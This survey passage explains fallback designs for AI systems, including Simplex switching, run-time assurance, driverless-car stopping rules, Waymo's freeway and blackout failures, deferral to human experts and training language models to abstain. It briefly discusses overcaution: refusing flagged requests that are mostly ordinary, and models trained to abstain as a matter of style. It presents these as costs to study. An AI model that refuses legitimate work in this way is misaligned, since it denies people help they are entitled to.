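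Error monitors for language models can use the confidence scores described earlier, such as agreement between repeated answers, self-evaluation and probes. Even together, these checks can miss an error when the question is in a well-tested language and on a permitted subject, and the model confidently gives the same wrong answer every time.

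## Choosing what the system does outside the assured region

When a monitor fires, the system needs a fallback response, which designers have to choose in advance. The best choice depends on how much time remains, whether a person can help, and how much harm the fallback could do.

| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed with more caution | Slower or smaller actions make errors less harmful | The system may still make the error |
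| Ask a question | Somebody can answer in time, and the answer would settle the matter | Nobody answers, or the system asks the wrong question |
| Give a hedged answer | The user can check the answer before relying on it | The user ignores the warning |
| Refuse | A wrong answer would do more harm than no answer | People with a legitimate need get no help |
| Switch to a simpler system | The simpler system has better evidence for this input | It performs poorly, or takes over too late |
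| Stop | Standing still is safe | The system blocks others or leaves a task half done |
| Withdraw the region from service | Failures recur and the system can't reliably recognise what causes them | Users also lose the service where it worked well |

Every response except withdrawal requires the system to notice, at the time, that something is wrong.

### Comparing the cost of errors and fallbacks

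Chow's rule, which compares the loss from a mistake with the loss from abstaining, also works for physical fallbacks. Suppose an error by a robotaxi causes a loss of 1,000, in some unit that covers both harm and inconvenience, and pulling into an empty parking bay causes a loss of 20. If p is the chance of an error before the next opportunity to stop, driving on causes an average loss of 1,000p. The car should therefore proceed only while p is below 20/1,000, or 2%.

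Stopping in an intersection is worse, because the car could block an ambulance or cause a rear-end crash. If we rate that harm at 200, the limit rises to 20%. A car with a 10% chance of error should therefore pull into a bay if it is beside one, but keep going if it is in the middle of an intersection. No fallback is safe everywhere, so designers need to consider the situations in which each one will take over.

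A cautious middle option can be better than either extreme. Suppose driving slowly adds a loss of 5 for the delay but reduces the loss caused by an error from 1,000 to 300. The table gives the average loss for each choice.

| Chance of error | Drive normally | Drive slowly | Stop in a bay | Stop in an intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 6.5 | 20 | 200 |
| 2% | 20 | 11 | 20 | 200 |
| 10% | 100 | 35 | 20 | 200 |
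| 70% | 700 | 215 | 20 | 200 |

At 2%, driving normally and stopping in the bay have the same expected loss, and driving slowly has about half as much. Driving slowly has the lowest expected loss between 0.7% and 5% if the car can reach a bay, and between 0.7% and 65% if it can stop only in the intersection.

The rule also shows how reliable an alarm has to be. In the earlier example of a detector with many false alarms, only 16% of alarms were right. Even if the model failed on every unfamiliar input and on no others, an alarm would mean a 16% chance of error. If the only options are to drive normally or stop, that chance is high enough to justify stopping in the parking bay but too low to justify stopping in the intersection.

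These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. An estimate of the harm from a fallback should account for the chance that the fallback itself fails. The harm can also depend on how many systems use the fallback at once, since fifty cars that stop in the same district can do more than fifty times the harm of one.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The *Simplex* design is the standard way to switch to a simpler system. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to 1994 work on testing new controllers safely. In Simplex, a monitor switches between a capable controller that nobody fully trusts and a simple one with good evidence behind it. The collision-avoidance hybrid and FEARL, described earlier, have much the same structure.

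The monitor has to act before the simple controller loses its ability to recover. Consider a robot that drives towards a wall at speed v, brakes with deceleration a, and takes a time t to react. It needs a distance of at least

vt + v²/(2a).

A robot moving at 3 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, needs 0.3 + 1.5 = 1.8 metres to stop. If its monitor triggers only when the wall is 1 metre away, the robot will crash even though the monitor detected the danger correctly. At 1 metre per second, the same robot needs only about 27 centimetres.

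In general, the monitor has to keep the system among the states from which the simple controller can recover. Engineers rarely know this set exactly, so they use a smaller one that they can compute, and accept that the monitor will sometimes switch earlier than necessary.

Nesti and colleagues did this for a pole that balances on the end of a motor-driven arm. A small neural network with 769 parameters normally controls the motor, and a standard linear controller is the fallback. The state x consists of four numbers, the angles of the arm and the pole and the speeds at which they change. The monitor treats a state as recoverable if

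xᵀPx < 1,

where P is a matrix that describes an ellipsoid around the balanced position. The left side is an instability index. It is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid.

When the index reaches 1, the linear controller takes over until the index falls below 0.1, when the network resumes control. For example, if the index goes from 0.9 to 1.02, then to 0.6 and 0.09, the linear controller takes over at 1.02 and the network resumes control only at 0.09. Without the gap between the two thresholds, the controllers could alternate rapidly and make the pole unstable, even if each could balance it alone.

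Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could still carry the pole beyond recovery before the next check. For a full guarantee, the monitor would have to predict the next state and judge that instead of the current one. They left this out because computing time was limited and because the ellipsoid seemed to lie well inside the true set of recoverable states. They simulated states on its boundary, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the linear controller recovered from every one. They note that such sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

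The motor needs a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976, which left little time to spare. A late output from the network isn't necessarily dangerous, because the monitor also checks that the output is fresh. In the published demonstration, a push sent the pole towards instability while the network was in control, and the linear controller brought it back. This shows that the mechanism works, but one recorded push is little evidence of how often it would fail.

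### A fallback for a rover

In their second experiment, Nesti and colleagues tested a wheeled rover on a course of about 20 metres in a corridor about 2 metres wide. A neural network steers, and a laser scanner measures the distance to obstacles ahead and on both sides. The fallback combines two responses from the menu, caution and stopping, based on three zones that the monitor defines around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, and one in the middle zone limits it to 1 metre per second. An obstacle in the inner zone stops the rover until a person allows it to continue.

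Nesti and colleagues tested the zones in three ways. They sent the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and the limits slowed it enough to prevent a collision. They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scanner cycle. Finally, they simulated an attacker who doubled the network's maximum speed from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven so fast in training, but the zones limited its speed and it finished the course without an emergency stop.

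The side zones have weaker support than the front one. Nesti and colleagues made them smaller because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in such a narrow corridor. They argue that this is safe because the network can't command more than 1 metre per second. The simulated attack removed that limit, so only the successful run supports the side zones at higher speeds.

The experiments also protect the fallback from failures in the network. Both controllers run on one computer, but a *hypervisor*, software that divides a computer into isolated parts, separates them. On the rover, the part with the monitor and fallback has no internet access and doesn't use the camera. The fallback should therefore keep working if the network's side crashes, is hacked or misreads an image. A faulty laser scanner would affect both sides, and Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor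 faults.

Aviation engineers call this general approach *run-time assurance*. In the standard ASTM F3269, monitors check a complex function and switch control to a recovery function when the aircraft approaches set limits. Engineers then have to prove much less about the complex function and more about the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which are usually small enough to verify.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes the same arrangement for robots and vehicles that use large AI models. It adds that components should report "unknown" or a degraded status when their assumptions fail. A vision system that reports only "no pedestrian" in thick fog gives the monitor no reason to switch.

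### Where a driverless car may stop

The pole has one safe state, but a car has many places to stop, some much better than others. The driving automation standard SAE J3016 calls the goal of a car's fallback the *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. A level 4 system must reach this state without relying on a person to take over, while level 3 requires a person who is ready to respond.

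A system needs working equipment to reach a good stopping place. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) distinguish cars that must keep driving in a limited way after a fault from cars that only need to carry out a final manoeuvre. The two kinds of car can need different backup hardware for the same fault. In their framework, the weakest necessary part determines what the car can still do. If its sensors keep 90% of normal performance but its steering keeps only 40%, a manoeuvre that needs both scores 40%.

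They also check each direction around the car separately. A car's perception may be good enough overall but too poor on one side for it to cross a lane and reach the shoulder. Their case study uses invented values, so it illustrates the reasoning but doesn't establish what a real car needs.

The word "minimal" sets no standard for how safe the final state must be. If a car can only stop in a busy lane, that may be its least risky option. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition should require a minimum level of safety, a change he has sought for four years. He was writing after a power cut in San Francisco, when Waymo's robotaxis stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, some blocking others. He thinks a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't is arguably level 3, even if its developer classifies it differently.

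A floor can't ensure a good stopping place after every fault, because a car whose steering fails in a tunnel without a shoulder has to stop in its lane. But it could require developers to show that such stops are rare, or to exclude roads with no acceptable stopping places from the operational design domain. Without a floor, a developer can satisfy the definition with a fallback that mostly transfers the risk to other road users.

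### Taking Waymo's cars off freeways

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after a series of incidents that had begun in the spring. The ban removed those freeways from the cars' operational design domain.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, contains Waymo's account of the first incidents. On six occasions in April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway work zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the work zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

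Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. It began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to freeways nine days later. The update improved the recognition of work zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when the software detected that the car might be in one. Slowing down is a cautious fallback, but it still depends on that detection.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026).

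The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 came upon a *traffic break* run by highway patrol officers. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a traffic break as police cars weaving slowly across all lanes with their lights on, so that nobody can pass. Officers do this to clear debris or to slow traffic before an accident scene. No sign or cone marks the closure, so drivers have to infer it from how the police cars move. The Waymo car tried to overtake, and Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder.

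That same day, Waymo had another software update ready, meant to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes marked as closed by cones, according to the federal recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

The DMV issued its order two days later, calling Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused them everywhere else. Before the pause, it had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

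On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, which appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. A recall of this kind changes the software or restricts its use, so the cars stay on the road. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy for closed freeway lanes, and its temporary remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

The other recall concerns people who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a car that followed an officer's directions and then had a collision after something temporarily hid the officer from view. A monitor that uses only the current image could classify such a situation as normal again. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

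Waymo emphasises that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company called them "largely isolated incidents" and described the recalls as standard steps in refining its technology. Waymo also says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, the DMV could still have good reason to act, because an average over all driving can hide poor performance in some conditions. Calculating a failure rate from the incidents would also require the number of work zones the cars handled correctly.

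Where the software failed to recognise a work zone, a better fallback would not have helped, because nothing would have triggered it. Stopping freeway service avoids this problem, because a car can look up on a map whether a road is a freeway, which is far easier than recognising every arrangement of cones, signs and police cars. The drawbacks are large, because Waymo also gives up all the ordinary freeway driving its cars did well, and passengers' trips move to surface streets, which have their own hazards.

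A system may still end up in a region from which it has been withdrawn. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if a police officer's detour leads onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. The car would still need some fallback for highways.

To return to California freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). By the earlier bound for clean tests, about 3,000 work-zone encounters without a wrongful entry would give 95% confidence that the rate of wrongful entries is below 1 in 1,000, provided the encounters are representative and use the new software. Waymo can gather some of this evidence on drives with a trained specialist behind the wheel, which Potter reports it is continuing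 on freeways.

### What developers ask of language models

For a chatbot, the least disruptive fallbacks are usually a question or a hedged answer. An *agent*, a model that carries out tasks such as editing files or sending payments, is like a car in that its errors may be impossible to undo and it can also stop in a bad place. If an agent has moved half of a company's records to a new database, stopping at once could leave both databases unusable. It would be better to raise doubts before starting, or to continue until the records are consistent.

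OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both documents rely heavily on the model's judgment when a situation is unclear. OpenAI explains the current version of its document in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). That version is founded on faithfulness to human intent. Under it, instructions are usually the clearest sign of what people value, and the model should use judgment when they don't cover a situation, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight.

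Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that when a long task runs into an obstacle, Claude should err on the side of caution and be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply or that a situation isn't real. Claude may report that it can't do the task as specified. Because waiting for a person can cause long delays, the constitution suggests that Claude find a way to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that people can reverse. It says the best time to pause is just before a destructive action.

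This advice about pausing fits the cost rule. Suppose asking a person costs $5. If the agent's next step would delete the only copy of some records, and a mistaken deletion would cost $1,000, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.5%. If the step is easy to reverse and a mistake would cost only $20, the agent should ask when the chance is above 25%.

The two approaches would often lead to the same action. Suppose someone tells an agent to delete old files, and one is the only copy of a signed contract. A model that follows the person's intent would doubt that they meant to include it, and a model that pauses before destructive actions would ask. In either case, the model first has to notice that the file is unusual. A written norm doesn't help when a model treats an unfamiliar situation as routine, just as a cautious driving mode doesn't help a car that hasn't detected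 the work zone.

### Routing requests to another model

Providers can also leave the decision to a separate component, a *router*, which sends some requests to a different model. A person in distress, for example, may need a more careful answer, and in September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which takes longer to work through its answer. A possible attacker should instead get less help, and in February 2026 OpenAI began sending requests that its systems flagged for cybersecurity risk from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2.

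Routing resembles Simplex, with the router as the monitor and the second model as the fallback. But the second model is usually a large, unverified neural network. If it was trained on similar data, it may fail on the same inputs, so developers need to show that it does better than the first model on the requests it will receive.

As with alarms for unfamiliar inputs, most of the requests a router diverts may be harmless. If 100 of 100,000 requests are risky, a router that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest diverts 90 risky requests and 999 ordinary ones. Refusing all 1,089 would turn away everyone who made those 999 ordinary requests, but a reasonably capable second model could still help most of them.

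The router also has to switch early enough. For a single reply, it can act any time before the user sees the text, but for an agent, it must act before an irreversible step. In a long conversation, the second model may take over after dozens of messages, including harmful replies from the first model. Good results on single messages are therefore weak evidence that the second model will respond well, especially since scores in Anthropic's self-harm tests were much lower for whole conversations than for single messages.

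## Handing uncertain cases to people

Many systems pass their hardest cases to a person instead of a second model. This fallback, called *deferral*, helps only if the person handles those cases better than the model would and can get to them in time.

### Choosing the cases that a person should get

A system that defers whenever its confidence falls below a threshold doesn't account for how well the person receiving the case would handle it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that looks for melanoma and is often wrong about a type without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that type, the model should answer even when its confidence is low. The paper proposes *learning to defer*, which trains the model to account for the person's strengths and weaknesses as well as its own.

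Suppose a skin clinic sees four kinds of case equally often, and the model defers when its chance of being right is below 80%. The figures are invented.

| Kind of case | Model right | Doctor right | Who decides under the threshold | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 97% | 95% | Model | Model |
| Melanoma without pigment | 70% | 60% | Doctor | Model |
| Rash the doctor knows well | 85% | 95% | Model | Doctor |
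| Blurred photograph | 60% | 80% | Doctor | Doctor |

With the threshold, 80.5% of decisions are right, which is worse than the 82.5% the doctor would get right alone. Giving each case to whoever is more likely to be right raises accuracy to 85.5%.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that this rule gives the fewest errors, and they train a network to follow it:

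1. Collect examples with correct labels, and record what the expert decided on each.
2. Add an extra output, "defer", to the classifier.
3. In training, reward the network for giving the correct label a high probability. If the expert was right, also reward it for giving "defer" a high probability.
4. In use, defer if "defer" gets the highest probability.

An ideally trained network gives label i the probability ηᵢ/(1 + q) and "defer" the probability q/(1 + q), where ηᵢ is the chance that label i is correct and q is the chance that the expert is right. For the melanoma without pigment, the best label gets 0.70/1.60, or 44%, and "defer" gets 0.60/1.60, or 37.5%, so the network answers.

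Training both decisions together also lets a small network concentrate on cases the expert handles badly. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who knew some of the ten categories perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five categories, their system was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a system that estimated the model's and the expert's confidence with two separate networks. With the full training set, its average advantage was about one percentage point.

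Better selection can also reduce the number of referrals. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added an estimate of the model's uncertainty to the learning-to-defer method. When the system looked for fluid around the lungs on X-rays, this reduced deferrals from 69% of patients to 36%, with the same score on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

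A combined system can be less fair than either of its parts. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, a classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets as offensive or hateful was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The simulated expert's gap was 3 points. A system that deferred to whichever of the two was more confident had a gap of 45 points.

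Madras and colleagues also used simulated decision-makers in their experiments. Real experts get tired and change their habits, and a hospital may have few records of what its doctors decide without the model. The method needs such records because it can't learn where a doctor is weak from correct labels alone.

Sometimes neither the model nor the doctor has enough information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) therefore gives clinical language models a separate option to ask for more facts about the patient. A missing test result might settle the case without taking any of the doctor's time. But models often answer when they should abstain. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), annotators judged that a clinician would have abstained on 38 of 49 altered medical questions, and the model abstained on only 5 of those 38.

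### How well people do on deferred cases

People's average accuracy is a poor guide to how they will do on the cases a model finds hard. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied the task of deciding whether an animal is present in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Individual volunteers had been right on 96.1% of images and the model on 97.2%.

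Bondi and colleagues then showed 198 people recruited online 80 images that the model had deferred. With no information about the model, they were right 58.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the recruits were not the original volunteers and the researchers had chosen images so that the model was right on exactly half. Still, the same images seemed to be difficult for both people and the model. Without seeing the model's prediction, people were right 66.3% of the time on images it had classified correctly and 50.5% of the time on those it had got wrong.

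Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy to 61.9%, perhaps because they expected a hard image and looked more carefully. Showing them the model's prediction generally lowered their accuracy. When they saw the prediction but weren't told about the deferral, they were right on 41.9% of the images the model had got wrong.

Telling people that an AI has deferred to them can also change which mistakes they make. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 US clinicians to treat written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, so each case needed three decisions. The clinicians treated the first three cases without AI. For the next six, one randomly chosen group saw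 all the AI's predictions. The other group saw "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones. The table covers only the decisions where the second group saw this message.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Told that the model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

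Hiding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw the mostly wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took "defers" to mean "no disease found", even though everyone in that group had to confirm that it didn't. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention to other diseases. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, although the two groups also differed in age and profession.

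The comparison with "no AI" is weaker than the comparison between the two AI groups. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the change, and after collecting the data, Jabbour and colleagues found a problem with how the first cases were selected. But the results are still a good reason to avoid estimating a combined system's accuracy the way many evaluations do, by adding the model's results on the cases it keeps to doctors' past results on the rest.

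A person can also overrule a system that was behaving correctly. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, injuring no one. Waymo says its cars can reject an agent's advice, but this one didn't.

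### How many cases people can review

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and defers 2% of them to people, who spend three minutes on each deferred case. Those 2,000 cases take 100 hours, or about 13 people working eight-hour shifts. If conditions change and the system defers 20%, the work rises to 1,000 hours and requires 125 people. The system may still be working as its designers intended, since it should defer more often when its predictions are less certain.

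If the company still has only 100 staff hours, 18,000 cases are left over at the end of the first day. Even if the deferral rate returns to 2% the next morning, new cases take up all of the staff's time and they never clear the backlog. With 125 staff hours a day, they could review 2,500 cases, so the first day would leave 17,500. Once the deferral rate returned to 2%, they could review 500 cases from the backlog each day and would clear it in five weeks.

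The deferral rule should therefore depend on how many cases are already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, show that the best policy is to defer when

cost of a wrong answer × chance that the model is wrong > M(b),

where M(b) is the full cost of adding a case to a queue of b others, including the delay it causes for later cases. In the earlier example of a €50 mistake and a €10 review, the limit was a 20% chance of error. If a long queue raises the full cost of a review to €30, the limit rises to 60%. If the queue is full, the system can't defer at all.

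This policy limits the backlog by letting the model answer more doubtful cases itself, which may be unacceptable in medicine or driving. The analysis also assumes that the experts are always right and that cases keep coming from an unchanging source. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) also uses long-run limits on each person's workload. Such methods can divide ordinary work sensibly, but a sudden event that makes thousands of cases difficult at once violates the assumption that the source doesn't change.

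### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars would sometimes also send a request for a remote worker to confirm the safest choice. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and says they had worked in smaller outages.

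The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many confirmation requests at once that the requests piled up, and cars waited in intersections and traffic lanes for answers. City officials, using Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. People had to move 63 cars by hand, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, which also lists at least three cars that got in the way of emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

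The surge also slowed the hotline that emergency workers use to get a stuck car moved. City dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo paused its service on Saturday evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

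Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some experts at first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo has consistently blamed the backlog. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that in January the company refused to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. The count of stops became public at a city hearing on 2 March, where a Waymo manager accepted responsibility for the communication failures.

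Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought the company couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He seems largely right, since the cars could generally cross a dark intersection. But the software's design also played a part, because the cars sent requests for help they may not have needed and stayed in the road while waiting for it.

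### Why simultaneous requests overwhelm the staff

Remote help can work well for one car but fail for a thousand. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request. On a normal day, each car averages one request every two hours. That makes about 500 requests an hour, which keeps only about four workers busy. If the requests are independent, the hourly number rarely strays far from 500, so ten workers seem more than enough.

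Suppose that in a blackout each car asks a worker for help after every 10 minutes of driving. Ten workers can answer 20 requests a minute, so they need 50 minutes to answer all 1,000 cars once. Each car drives for 10 minutes and then waits for about 40, so about 800 cars are stopped at any moment. Doubling the staff would still leave about 600 cars waiting, and the company would need nearly 50 workers to keep up.

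Waiting cars also block streets and create difficult situations for other cars, which then send help requests too. Surfing Complexity's *Saturation* (2025) points out that a company can rent more computers within minutes but can't add trained people that quickly.

Outsiders can't do this calculation for the real fleet because they don't know how often the cars request help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February, or one for every 43. All seven self-driving companies covered in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to disclose how often their cars request help.

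Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars send fewer requests to people. It can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so cars cross dark intersections without sending a request. One person's decision then covers hundreds of cars. This removes a check in unusual conditions, so Waymo needs good evidence that its cars can do this safely. The crossings they made without a request could provide some of that evidence.

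The change helps only when Waymo has anticipated the cause. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused service in the city again in November 2026, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Koopman worries about an earthquake, which could knock out traffic signals, block roads and disable phone networks at the same time. In *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025), he said that regulators should demand proof that companies could handle one.

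Two other measures work even if nobody predicted the cause. The first is a time limit on each request, after which the car switches to a fallback that needs no human help. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull over if they can't reach a remote worker in time. The second is to monitor the total number of requests, as with alarms for unfamiliar inputs, and stop sending out cars once it rises well above normal.

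### Reading medical scans

Deferral is easier to manage in medical screening, where a scan can usually wait a day or two and the number of appointments limits the number of scans. Radiologists already read these scans, so the hospital can handle deferred cases as it did before it adopted the AI.

CoDoC, a well-known example that Dvijotham and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an existing AI tool's confidence score to decide whether to use the tool's reading of a scan or the clinicians'. It uses past cases to learn the score ranges in which clinicians did better than the tool. On historical mammograms from the UK, it gave 25% fewer false alarms than the standard procedure, in which two people read each scan and a further review settles disagreements. It missed the same share of cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three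 of five commercial AI tools. Because these were past cases, the clinicians had read them without knowing that an AI had deferred to them, and the results of Jabbour and colleagues suggest that knowing could matter.

A more recent system grades liver scarring on CT scans and sends only some patients to a radiologist. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that the system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%. Learning to defer requires the model and the person to have different strengths, and here radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most severe stage, while the model was better at early scarring.

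Savings this large leave a hospital more exposed if something such as a new scanner makes the model's confidence suddenly drop. If the system starts deferring every patient, radiologists who normally see 26.3% of patients will have almost four times as much work, and those who normally see 8% will have more than twelve times as much. A hospital that has cut staff to match the lower workload would then have to delay results or find radiologists elsewhere. It could limit this risk by keeping some radiologist time in reserve and trying new scanners on a few patients before using them for everyone.

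## Training models to hold back on unfamiliar inputs

Besides adding monitors, fallbacks and human reviewers to a finished model, developers can train the model itself to abstain or ask for help when it is likely to be wrong. They usually have few examples of the inputs that worry them most, so they have to shape the model's behaviour on those inputs indirectly.

### The default answer

As inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards one constant answer. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports this in image and text models on eight datasets. The constant is usually close to the best answer the network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of photographs from ten categories, that answer is a probability of 10% for each category.

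Each layer of a neural network multiplies the previous layer's values by learned weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. An unfamiliar input tends to produce patterns that the weights barely respond to, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output. In the trained networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the biases alone produced roughly the best single answer to use for every input.

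This is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues that a ReLU network usually approaches 100% confidence far from its training data. The theorem covers inputs multiplied by ever larger numbers, which strengthens whatever signal they carry. Kang and colleagues tested noise, rotation and changes of style, which tend to weaken the signal. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and they can't yet predict when the drift will occur.

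A designer can exploit the drift by choosing a training task whose constant answer is cautious. In one experiment, networks learned to predict the reward for each possible response to a photograph: +1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, always choosing the same one earns

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

on average, so abstaining is the best constant response. As the photographs became noisier, the predicted rewards drifted towards −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining. The system picked the response with the highest predicted reward, so it abstained more and more often.

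An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct response in its training data. The classifier and the reward predictor earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor outperformed the classifier as the images became less familiar, without needing any examples of unfamiliar images.

### What language models learn from questions they can't answer

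Language models have defaults too, which come from fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of examples that shapes how a model responds. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) examines fine-tuning examples about facts that the model never learned in its earlier training. The model can't connect such a question with its answer, but it can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. If the examples give birthdays of obscure people, it learns to produce a plausible date.

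To find the unfamiliar questions in TriviaQA, the researchers had the model, Llama 2 7B, answer each question 12 times and counted the wrong answers. They then fine-tuned three versions that differed only in their labels:

- With the correct answer on every example, the model gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar examples, it gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar.
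- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed without regard to familiarity, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The third model had learned to abstain as a matter of style, regardless of what it knew. A developer who copies refusals from another model's training data risks the same result, since the two models know different things. Even labels made for the model being trained go out of date as further training changes what it knows.

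Rewards can also set a model's default response to unfamiliar inputs. On four-option questions, the researchers gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess earned −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed when abstaining also scored −3 and increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0.

For long texts such as biographies, developers often use a *reward model*, a second network that scores each reply during training. If all the unfamiliar examples in its training data are correct replies, it gives high scores to unfamiliar replies by default, including invented ones. Kang and colleagues found that overly high scores did more harm than overly low ones. They therefore trained reward models to avoid overestimating unfamiliar replies, which made the resulting language models more factual.

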